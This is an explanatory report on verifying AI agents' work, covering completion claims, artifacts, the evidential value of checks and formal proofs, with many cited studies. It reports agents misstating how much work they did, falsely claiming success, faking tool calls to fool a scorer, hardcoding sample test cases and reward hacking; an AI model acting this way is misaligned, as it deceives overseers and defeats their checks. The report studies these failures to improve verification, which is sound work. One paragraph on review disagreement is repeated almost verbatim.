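# Verifying AI Work Without Checkable Ground Truth: When to Require Proof and What False Checks Cost

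## What does it mean to verify a piece of AI work?

An AI agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and browse the web as well as answer questions, often working for hours with nobody watching. When it stops, it usually makes a completion claim, which is a report that it has done what someone asked. Agents sometimes report work they did not do, so a common recommendation is to demand proof of completion, which means accepting a completion claim only if it comes with an artifact. An artifact is a trace the work leaves, such as a file, a test log, a screenshot or a record of tool calls (the commands the agent sent to other programs). Verifying the work means finding out whether it is sound, and artifacts help with that far more in some kinds of work than in others.

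Suppose an agent reports that it has finished two jobs. One was to fix a company's login page, which had been rejecting passwords with accented letters. The other was to draft a recommendation for the board on whether to close a regional office.

For the login page, a manager can demand the lines of code that changed, the log of a test run, and a recording of a customer logging in with such a password. The manager can also try it directly. For the recommendation, the manager can demand the file itself, a list of the documents the agent opened, and a comparison of the draft's figures with the company's accounts. These are worth having, but an agent could supply all of them and still give bad advice.

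### Four claims inside "done"

"Done" can contain at least four separate claims, and the two jobs differ in how many of them an artifact can reach.

| Claim | Login page | Board recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took the actions it reports | Changed code, command log | The file, the record of documents opened |
| The output meets the stated requirements | A test that logs in with an accented password | A checklist of length, sections and figures |
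| The requirements capture what the person wanted | Asking whether accented letters were the customers' only problem | Asking whether the board wanted one answer or a set of options |
| The output is good | Review by an engineer who maintains the code | The judgement of people who know the business |

An agent's artifacts usually show whether it acted, and often whether its output meets the stated requirements, but they seldom show whether those requirements were the right ones or whether the result is good. Software engineers have long made a similar distinction between checking that a product is built correctly and checking that it is the right product to build.

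Even in programming, where tests are plentiful, work can pass its tests and still not be good. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, on which an automated grader runs tests against each proposed fix. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluator METR asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that roughly half of the passing fixes were not good enough to merge in the maintainers' judgment. The inconsistency was large, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. Some of their objections concerned style and project conventions. In other cases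 the fix broke other code or did not resolve the problem, so the tests had missed a failure to meet the requirements themselves. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the share may well be different for current agents.

The gap between stated requirements and what someone wanted is easier to see in mathematics, where output can be checked almost perfectly. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four criteria. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Several independent checking programs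 accepted that proof. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The fourth criterion was that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it, and for this the communities relied on experts who had read the statement carefully. They also looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in the proof, because mathematicians want that understanding too and no checking program supplies it.

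Reading the statement matters because Lean can accept code that states the wrong theorem. The four criteria come from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The post includes a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. The statement still compiles, though no valid proof of it could. That limits the damage, but there is no such protection when the mistaken statement is true and merely weaker than the intended one. OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and by the post's count, the code for around 38 of them does not state the main theorem of the paper. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity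 conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline result in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, so a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main result" would have been making their own assumption.

The reading can also be slow. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of the finite simple groups (the building blocks of finite symmetry), and just understanding what it proved requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

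People can narrow the gap by writing down more of what they want. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) recommends that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, turn any correction they keep making by hand into a written check that the agent runs. One example is a rule against any database change that drops a column without a step to fill in the affected data. The team presumably wanted that all along, but once someone writes it down, it becomes a stated requirement that a program can test. This works well for wishes that a person can put into a rule, but a wish like "Tell the board what it most needs to hear" is harder to write as a testable rule.

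### Ground truth, checks and their two errors

Ground truth is the fact or agreed answer used to judge whether a piece of work is right or wrong. For the login page, it is whether the affected customers can log in. The board recommendation has no such fact or answer on the day the agent delivers it.

A check is any procedure that gives a piece of work a pass, a fail, or a score. Anthropic uses the word about as broadly in its guide to Claude Code, where a check can be a test suite, a script that compares output with a stored example, or a screenshot compared with a design. A check stands in for ground truth, but it can accept defective work (a false pass) or reject sound work (a false failure).

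OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, but its later audit found many cases of both errors. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate review by experienced engineers put the number at 249. Some tests produced many false failures, rejecting working fixes because they lacked implementation details that the task description never mentioned. Others barely tested the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. In a further group, the task description itself was misleading or left out requirements. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

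The two reviews differed most over false passes. The engineers identified thin test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. I would not read too much into a single comparison, but it fits a general difficulty.

The two reviews differed most on false passes. Thin test coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

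Whoever did the work tends to complain about a false failure, but a false pass can go unnoticed. Tests, people and AI reviewers all produce false failures. Anthropic warns that a model asked to find gaps in a piece of work will usually report some even when the work is sound.

### How much a pass is worth

Evidential value is how much a pass should change one's belief that the work is sound. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives it most simply in odds:

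odds after a pass = odds before × (share of sound work that passes ÷ share of defective work that passes)

Suppose the manager thinks the agent's work has a 50% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that the check passes 95% of sound work and 90% of defective work. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability that the work is sound only from 50% to about 51%.

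If a stricter check passes only 10% of defective work and still passes 95% of sound work, the ratio of the two rates becomes 9.5, and a pass raises the probability that the work is sound from 50% to about 90%. Out of 200 jobs, half of them sound, the lax check passes 95 sound jobs and 90 defective ones, while the strict check passes 95 sound jobs and 10 defective ones.

Both checks treat sound work identically, so only defective work can reveal the difference between them. The probability that work is sound after passing a check also depends on the starting belief. If only one job in ten is sound, a pass on the strict check raises that probability to about 51%, no higher than a pass on the lax check does from a starting probability of 50%.

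The strength of evidence also depends on the claim it is meant to support. The existence of a draft recommendation is nearly conclusive evidence that the agent wrote something, but it is almost no evidence that the recommendation is good, because a bad recommendation would also have produced a draft.

### The rule of proof before claims

Makers of coding agents now design them to provide proof of their work. Google (2025) introduced Antigravity, a platform for running such agents, partly under the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". The company argued that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious, so the agent produces task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and browser recordings that a user can understand at a glance. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* also lists code changes and a final walkthrough in which the agent explains what it did and verifies the results.

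Google uses "artifact" more broadly than this report does. A browser recording is a trace of something that happened. A plan is written before the work starts, so even an excellent one doesn't show that the agent did the work. The explanatory part of a walkthrough is the agent's own account, which makes it close to a completion claim. A screenshot can show whether a button is now blue, but a screenshot of the login page would look the same before and after the repair.

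Anthropic tells users to have Claude Code show evidence of success rather than assert it, such as the test output, the command with its result, or a screenshot. According to its guide, an agent without a check to run stops when the work looks done, and the user has to find every mistake. Users can install a script that keeps the agent from ending its turn until a check passes, but Claude Code lets the turn end after the script has blocked it eight times in a row. An agent that has stopped may not have passed the check, so the user still needs to see the output.

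A stricter version comes from the programmer Jesse Vincent's *Superpowers* (2025), a collection of written instructions for coding agents with more than 271,000 stars on GitHub. One instruction, *Verification Before Completion*, sets an "Iron Law": "NO COMPLETION CLAIMS WITHOUT FRESH VERIFICATION EVIDENCE". Before claiming success, the agent must identify the command that would prove the claim, run it in full even if it has been run before, read the whole output, and compare the output with the claim.

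The instruction requires different evidence for different claims. Before the agent says that a bug is gone, it must test for the original symptom, not just change the code. Before it says that it has met the requirements, it must check them line by line, even if the tests pass. For a regression test, which is meant to catch a bug if it returns, the agent must run the test with the fix in place, remove the fix and watch the test fail, then restore the fix and watch the test pass. This routine bears on the odds above because it shows that the test rejects at least one piece of defective work, which a single pass cannot show.

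Vincent wrote all this for software, where there is usually a command to run, but the rule covers any statement that implies completion or correctness. The first step is to name the command that proves the claim, and there is no good one for the board recommendation. The agent can still run something, such as a word count, a spelling check or a search for the required headings, and attach the output, but a foolish recommendation would pass these checks about as often as a wise one.

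Verification theatre is checking that looks like verification but provides little or no evidence. The artifact it produces can be genuine and still give the person who receives it almost no more reason to trust the work.

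## When does proof of completion prove something?

The best reason to demand artifacts is that a completion claim is weak evidence without one. Agents that finish a job report that they have finished, but in recent experiments, most agents that had not finished either reported the same thing or didn't mention what was left undone. The software around an agent usually logs every command, so a record that contradicts a false report may already exist. A program can do much of the work of comparing the report with the log, because it doesn't have to judge the quality of the agent's work.

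### Files that agents said they had read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The definition does not depend on intent or on the quality of the work, so an agent that says it read a file it never opened has overclaimed even if its conclusions are correct.

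The OverclaimBench test consists of five jobs that each involve reviewing a folder of files. The agent has to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a set of mathematical proofs before sign-off, audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of some cloud infrastructure, or decide whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files for each job fit within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so length didn't prevent any agent from reading them all. Nobody broke the agents' tools or pressured the agents to lie. The instructions asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

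The study tested twelve models, eight proprietary and four with open weights. Each did every job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

A program used the record to identify which files each agent had touched. A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is lenient, since a single line in a list of search results is enough. Lines read by a subagent (a second agent that the first gives part of the job) also counted. An AI judge (a language model that grades work) then compared each agent's report with the list of files it had not touched. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap.

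| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs were misleading. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. An agent could truthfully claim to have looked at every file and still have done a thin review. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

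Each folder also contained one to four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. This is a correlation, but the runs with false claims probably missed more because they had read less. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to see it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects, at 76.8%, but the admission let users know that someone still had to review the rest.

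Two possible remedies did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade subagents. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to touch every file, but when they missed some, 83% to 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. OpenAI had tried to train an earlier model not to make false claims by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

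These rates come from long, demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, the GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have successors, whose rates could differ.

### Claims of success after a visible failure

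Some evidence on newer models comes from robotics. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or inserting a graphics card. The agent had to decide when it was done, because reaching the goal did not end an attempt. A separate program determined whether it had succeeded.

Opus 5.5 claimed success at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so at the end of 70.9%. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Opus 5.5 and 92.1% for GPT-6 Astra). Another look would often have revealed the failure. For 23 of the tasks, the researchers showed a fresh AI judge only the final camera images that the agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Opus 5.5's false claims and 80.9% of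 GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge was a fresh instance of the same model.

These figures also let us estimate roughly how strong a completion claim is as evidence. Opus 5.5 claimed success in 94.6% of its attempts, and 26.0% of those claims were false. Combined with the 82.1% figure, this implies that about 70% of attempts succeeded and that the model claimed success in nearly all of them. A claim therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.2, which should raise one's estimate of the probability that the task succeeded from about 70% to 74%. For GPT-6 Astra, the multiplier is about 1.4, and the probability rises from about 72% to 78%.

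In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or tune other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with their records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on agents tuned towards a target. These shares are lower than the 80.4% from OverclaimBench, but the results are hard to compare because OverclaimBench covers only incomplete runs and counts silence as well as false claims.

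The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. On this small sample, reports that admit partial failure deserve more trust than reports that claim completion.

The agents that came out of this process also overclaimed. In 13 of the 33 cases where a coding agent delivered an extended product, the product reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One of these products, a modified version of the documentation tool OpenWiki, left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every hidden test case but reported the run as complete.

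### What makes an artifact good evidence

Asking agents for more explanation does not fix this. OverclaimBench instructed its agents to explain the scope of their reviews, and many of the explanations were false. An artifact is useful if defective work rarely comes with one, just as a check is strict if defective work rarely passes it. Defective work can acquire a convincing artifact in several ways, and each suggests a condition that a useful artifact should meet.

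An agent could fake an artifact it writes itself, so something else should produce the artifact. A log from the surrounding software is better than the agent's description of what it ran, as long as the agent cannot edit the log. Smyth and colleagues recount an incident this year in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their records and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

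An artifact may also be out of date, or the result of a lucky run. If someone else can re-run the check, they don't have to trust the old result, but re-running it has to be possible in practice. Anthropic asked the mathematician who wrote the Xena post to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His machine soon ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

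A real, repeatable result can support a claim close to the one at issue without supporting that claim itself. For example, a robot can place every domino successfully and still leave the spacing wrong. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed each object, and these agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. When the agent was told about failed steps, it still claimed success in 81.2% of its failed attempts, down from 87.5%, in a small comparison of 60 attempts per version.

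Similarly, checking an answer shows much less about how the agent got it than about whether it is right. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, planted either the right answer or a matching wrong one in material that some small, older models could consult. The models scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the right answer planted. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with the next question should therefore care how it got this answer, though someone who needs only this answer may not.

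The artifact should cover the whole job. In AgentSWE, the coding agents could see two sample cases for each agent they had to build from scratch. Eleven of the agents they built scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples but averaged 9.9 on hidden cases that tested the rest of the written requirements. One coding agent had written the two sample cases into its code.

Partial coverage can make even a strict check much weaker evidence. Suppose the check described earlier, which passes 95% of sound work and 10% of defective work, covers only half of the places where a defect might be, and each defective job has one defect, equally likely to be in either half. The check still passes 10% of the defective jobs whose defect is in the covered half, but it passes all of the others, so it passes 55% of defective jobs overall. A pass then multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 0.95 ÷ 0.55,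 or about 1.7, instead of 9.5. If the probability that the work is sound starts at 50%, a pass raises it to about 63%, compared with about 90% under full coverage.

Finally, defective work should fail to produce the artifact, and the most direct way to check is to try it with defective work. Vincent does this for one test by removing a bug fix and watching the test fail. Smyth and colleagues similarly confirmed that a model reported each defect they had planted when it reviewed only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it.

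For the login page that rejected accented passwords, three common artifacts compare as follows.

| Condition | Passing test suite | Screenshot of the login page | Written summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something other than the agent produced it | Yes, if the agent could not edit the tests or the log | Partly, since the browser draws the page but the agent chooses the moment | No |
| Someone else can re-run it | Yes | They can take another | No, only ask for another |
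| It bears on the exact claim | Only if a test logs in with an accented password | No, it shows what the page looks like | Yes, it can state the claim word for word |
| It covers the whole job | As far as the tests go | No, it shows one page at one moment | It can say that it does |
| Defective work would fail to produce it | Likely, if the test fails without the fix | No, the page looks the same either way | No |

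The written summary is weak evidence because the agent can word it however it likes, which is also why it can match the claim more closely than any log. The screenshot would be much better if it showed the customer's account page just after a login with an accented password, and a recording of the login would be better still. A test suite can meet all five conditions, but the manager can't tell from the words "all tests passed" whether this one does.

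### Evidence for each claim, and the option of no verdict

A single overall pass on a long job can hide the fact that nobody checked some of its claims. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks an agent's work into separate claims and attaches evidence to each. One language model lists the claims. Another writes the acceptance criteria from the original task, without seeing the agent's account of its work. This keeps the agent from narrowing the goal, for instance from "the program works" to "the tests I was given pass". Other models propose a check for each criterion, run it and review the result. The system saves the evidence so that someone else can repeat the check.

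None of these models can award a pass. An ordinary program combines the results under fixed rules, and a check that crashes or times out never counts in the work's favour. The possible verdicts are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted. The verdict is unverified if the only evidence for the final result is the record of what the agent did, because that record does not show the files' current state.

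One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents do through a command line, called for a program that finds a small matrix's dominant eigenvector (a direction the matrix only stretches) faster than a standard library does. The correctness tests kept resetting the random number generator, so they tried only one matrix of each size. The speed test generated 100 more of each size but didn't check the answers. One agent's program passed with full marks.

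The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer broke the condition stated in the task. That matrix mixed entries of around 10²³ with entries near 1. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, meaning that it earned the score without doing the task. The failure could also be a numerical bug on extreme inputs, although the agent delivered the code unchanged after its own stress test found a similar failure.

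In a broader test, the system ranked five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The ranking mattered for only the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first, sometimes in a tie, on 30 of them. The same language model did so on 24 when it simply scored the records, and the best published scoring method, which used a different model, did so on about 28.

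In two of the six misses, the system verified a failing attempt because its checks relied on material the agent had left behind. In two more, it refuted the only passing attempt because it read a clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, so it marked every attempt unverified and had little basis for choosing between them.

Sun and colleagues also connected the verifier to an agent while the agent worked. The agent then solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63; 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems, up from 8; and 45 of 50 computer security tasks, up from 37. On the mathematics and Terminal-Bench tasks, an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to go back to work, up to three times for each final claim.

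Telling an agent to test its own work may achieve less than Sun and colleagues' verifier. When Wang and colleagues asked coding agents to write extra test cases and run what they had built from start to finish, the average score on one task rose from 39.2 to 48.9, an increase within the normal variation between runs. On another task, the score barely changed. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different tasks and models. The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an agent given the same extra computing power to use another way.

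Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, put the question of what a record can prove more formally. By their definition, evidence is sufficient for a claim if any two runs that leave the same evidence also agree on whether the claim is true. Write E(r) for the evidence that run r leaves, and C(r) for whether the claim is true of that run. Then the condition is:

if E(r₁) = E(r₂), then C(r₁) = C(r₂), for every pair of possible runs

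When evidence is sufficient, a defective job can never leave the same evidence as a sound one, so a check that reads the evidence correctly will never pass a defective job. The screenshot of the login page is not sufficient evidence.

Zhu and Chang applied this to a simulated market with AI buyers and sellers. They considered twelve claims, such as how much profit a seller made and whether two versions of an experiment differed only in the factor being tested. By their standard, neither a transcript with the reported outcome nor a generic signed log settled any of the twelve. A signature can show that nobody altered a log afterwards, but it cannot add information the log never contained, such as the private value a buyer placed on a room. Their own, more detailed receipts settled all twelve, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they designed the receipts around those claims.

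They check coverage separately, because a set of perfect records can still leave out the runs that went badly. To catch such omissions, they sign a list of every planned run before any of them starts. In a trial with 30 planned transactions, they withheld one final record, and the verdict on coverage changed from pass to inconclusive. When they withheld the private data instead, coverage still passed but the claims about money became inconclusive. An obvious weakness of the prototype is that one operator held all the signing keys.

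A manager can do a simpler version of this. Before the agent starts, the manager lists the files it must review, and afterwards compares the list with the log. If the log is missing, the manager should enter "not checked".

### The Riemann hypothesis as a best case

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as good as an artifact can be, because it is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, then the theorem follows from the stated axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

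Alpöge and Claude produced the proof, but other people had written the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and the programs that checked the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported adding the statement to Mathlib. A dishonest or careless author could have altered Mathlib's definitions in a way that made the theorem easier to prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by confirming that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte.

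Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Sutherland posted the commands to run and the exported proof, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. The fastest independent checker, con-leche, needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on a machine running 64 threads. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started from Alpöge's published archive and got the same result on a different university's servers.

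The checks also covered the whole proof. A Lean author can mark an unproved step with "sorry" and the file will still compile, so compiling alone does not show that a proof is complete. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and then had Lean list every assumption behind the five main theorems. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel is software, so a bug in it could have let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike this year in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. Using several checkers helps, because they are unlikely to share the same bug. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes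 with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not reach them.

Older versions of con-leche and of another checker, con-ron, could not handle one construction in the proof. Sutherland recorded their result as "declined" and noted that this was not a rejection.

People still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the right one. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example of a faulty statement that, unlike the misstated Fermat's Last Theorem, has a valid proof. The intended theorem is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. The faulty version says that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. Lean accepts a proof of it because 4 is not prime, so the theorem makes no claim about any number. Every checker would accept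 that proof, so re-running them would not reveal the mistake.

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in two lines. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, equals zero at a number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The experts who vetted this statement also had to check the library definitions it depends on, including the definition of the zeta function, but nobody had to read the 17 million lines of proof to know that the hypothesis was true.

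The artifact also matched the claim unusually well because there was no separate written proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge released Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper containing one. When there is such a paper, the Lean code may not verify its proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof that OpenAI announced. The Lean proof can establish its own theorem without showing whether the written argument is sound.

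Because there was no paper, mathematicians also had a proof they could trust before they could follow it. By 22 November, two days after the release, Rubinstein had used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language. The draft still relied on the Lean code for the central inequality and listed the parts not yet written up.

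## Which work has no checkable answer, and why?

Some work has no checkable answer because nobody can state precisely what would make an answer correct. Experts could state the Riemann hypothesis in two lines of Lean, and a computer could then check any proof written in Lean, but nobody can write a similar specification for a board's decision about a regional office. People call that kind of work "hard to verify", but they also use the phrase for a tedious audit of 4,000 invoices, which can be done if someone pays for it.

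Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to check: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the results track quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank. Engineers can often make checking faster and run more checks at once with more money or better tools, but neither will produce agreement on what a good solution is.

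### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. With a fuzzy task, it is harder to specify what makes the output good, and reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies.

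Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. One example from Bowkis and colleagues is deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Cases such as minibuses, trams and a bus half hidden behind a lorry make the criteria hard to write down, but almost anyone can look at the picture and answer correctly. A manager can therefore check the answer without the criteria a programmer would need to write fixed rules.

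Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues define these as tasks that have no clear criteria and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Systematic mistakes are harder to correct than random ones. A majority vote among five reviewers removes most of their random slips, but if all five make the same mistake, the majority answer is wrong too.

The spectrum leaves out the cost and delay of checking an answer. Whether a bridge will stand for a hundred years is a clear yes-or-no question, but the engineer who approves the design will probably die before the hundred years are up.

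### Seven causes

At least seven things can stop someone from checking a piece of work, and the decision about the regional office could involve all of them.

| Cause | In the office decision | Can money, time or better tools remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is expensive | Whether the draft sums up thousands of customer contracts correctly | Yes |
| The answer comes too late | Whether the region's customers stay after the closure | Yes, by waiting, but the board has to decide first |
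| Nobody fully specified the goal | Whether the board would give up some profit to keep its staff | Often, if someone asks the board |
| Competent people disagree | How much a loyal workforce is worth | Only the part that comes from missing facts or careless reading |
| Nobody can observe the alternative | What would have happened if the office had stayed open | Not for this office, though records of similar closures give an average |
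| Testing would do the harm | Whether staff would resign on hearing of the plan | Only by testing something safer, which may behave differently |
| Human judgement is systematically wrong | How soon the savings arrive, if managers always guess too early | Not by asking more managers, but a measurement might |

The simplest of these reasons is expense. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied the long research reports that AI agents compile from scientific literature. An expert can need hours to check one claim, and a report may contain hundreds. Building a test set of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours. The researchers also built a checking agent that cost about $1.16 per claim and agreed with the test set's labels 83.4% of the time, so a tool can make this checking far cheaper if the user can accept some mistakes.

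A task can also look uncheckable because nobody has made a decent attempt at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest models got nowhere near a correct result, so there was nothing in their work for a check to measure. Better models produced work that could be measured without a better check.

The answers that come from waiting are often poor. NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each submitted paper. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) checked how often the papers submitted in 2014 had been cited after seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Scores did correlate with citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that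 the review process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, so this was only a partial answer, and it came seven years after the conference had to make its decisions.

An unclear goal makes work hard to check as well as hard to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark consists of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) put the full context of each task in the prompt, but they acknowledge that working out what the task is often takes effort in real jobs. Models did worse when the prompt gave them less context. Talking to whoever wants the work can clear up much of the uncertainty, although some people learn what they want only by reading a draft they dislike.

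Sometimes people can observe what would have happened otherwise. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which showed how those papers would have fared with different reviewers. In 2021 this added about 10% to the reviewing workload. But a company can't copy its regional office, close one copy and keep the other open. If it had hundreds of offices, it could close some at random and compare, but that would show the average effect of a closure, not whether closing this particular office was wise.

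Other tests are possible but too harmful to run. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an advanced AI system that might cause serious harm if it had the chance. Its developers can't safely give it that chance, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the real system, which is itself a fuzzy task.

Bowkis and colleagues use an example from the history of physics to illustrate systematic error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, so asking more of them would not have exposed the mistake. The field gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Better tools can therefore remove systematic error, but in 1880 nobody knew that the aether was the belief to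 test. Bowkis and colleagues add that such correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence.

### How often experts agree

Researchers have measured many times how much competent people disagree. In GDPval, professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and ranked them, taking more than an hour over each comparison. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between two documents at random. The graders often weighed structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so some of the disagreement was probably about taste.

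Graders can give the same work quite different scores even when they share a reference answer. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases scored answers using the same case and solution materials. Only 46.7% of score pairs were within ten percentage points of each other. Agreement also seems to depend on the subject. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters of student writing reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but on only 5 of 31 in economics.

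The most detailed analysis, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), covers HealthBench, a test in which physicians decide whether an AI system's answer to a health question meets a written criterion. It examined 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

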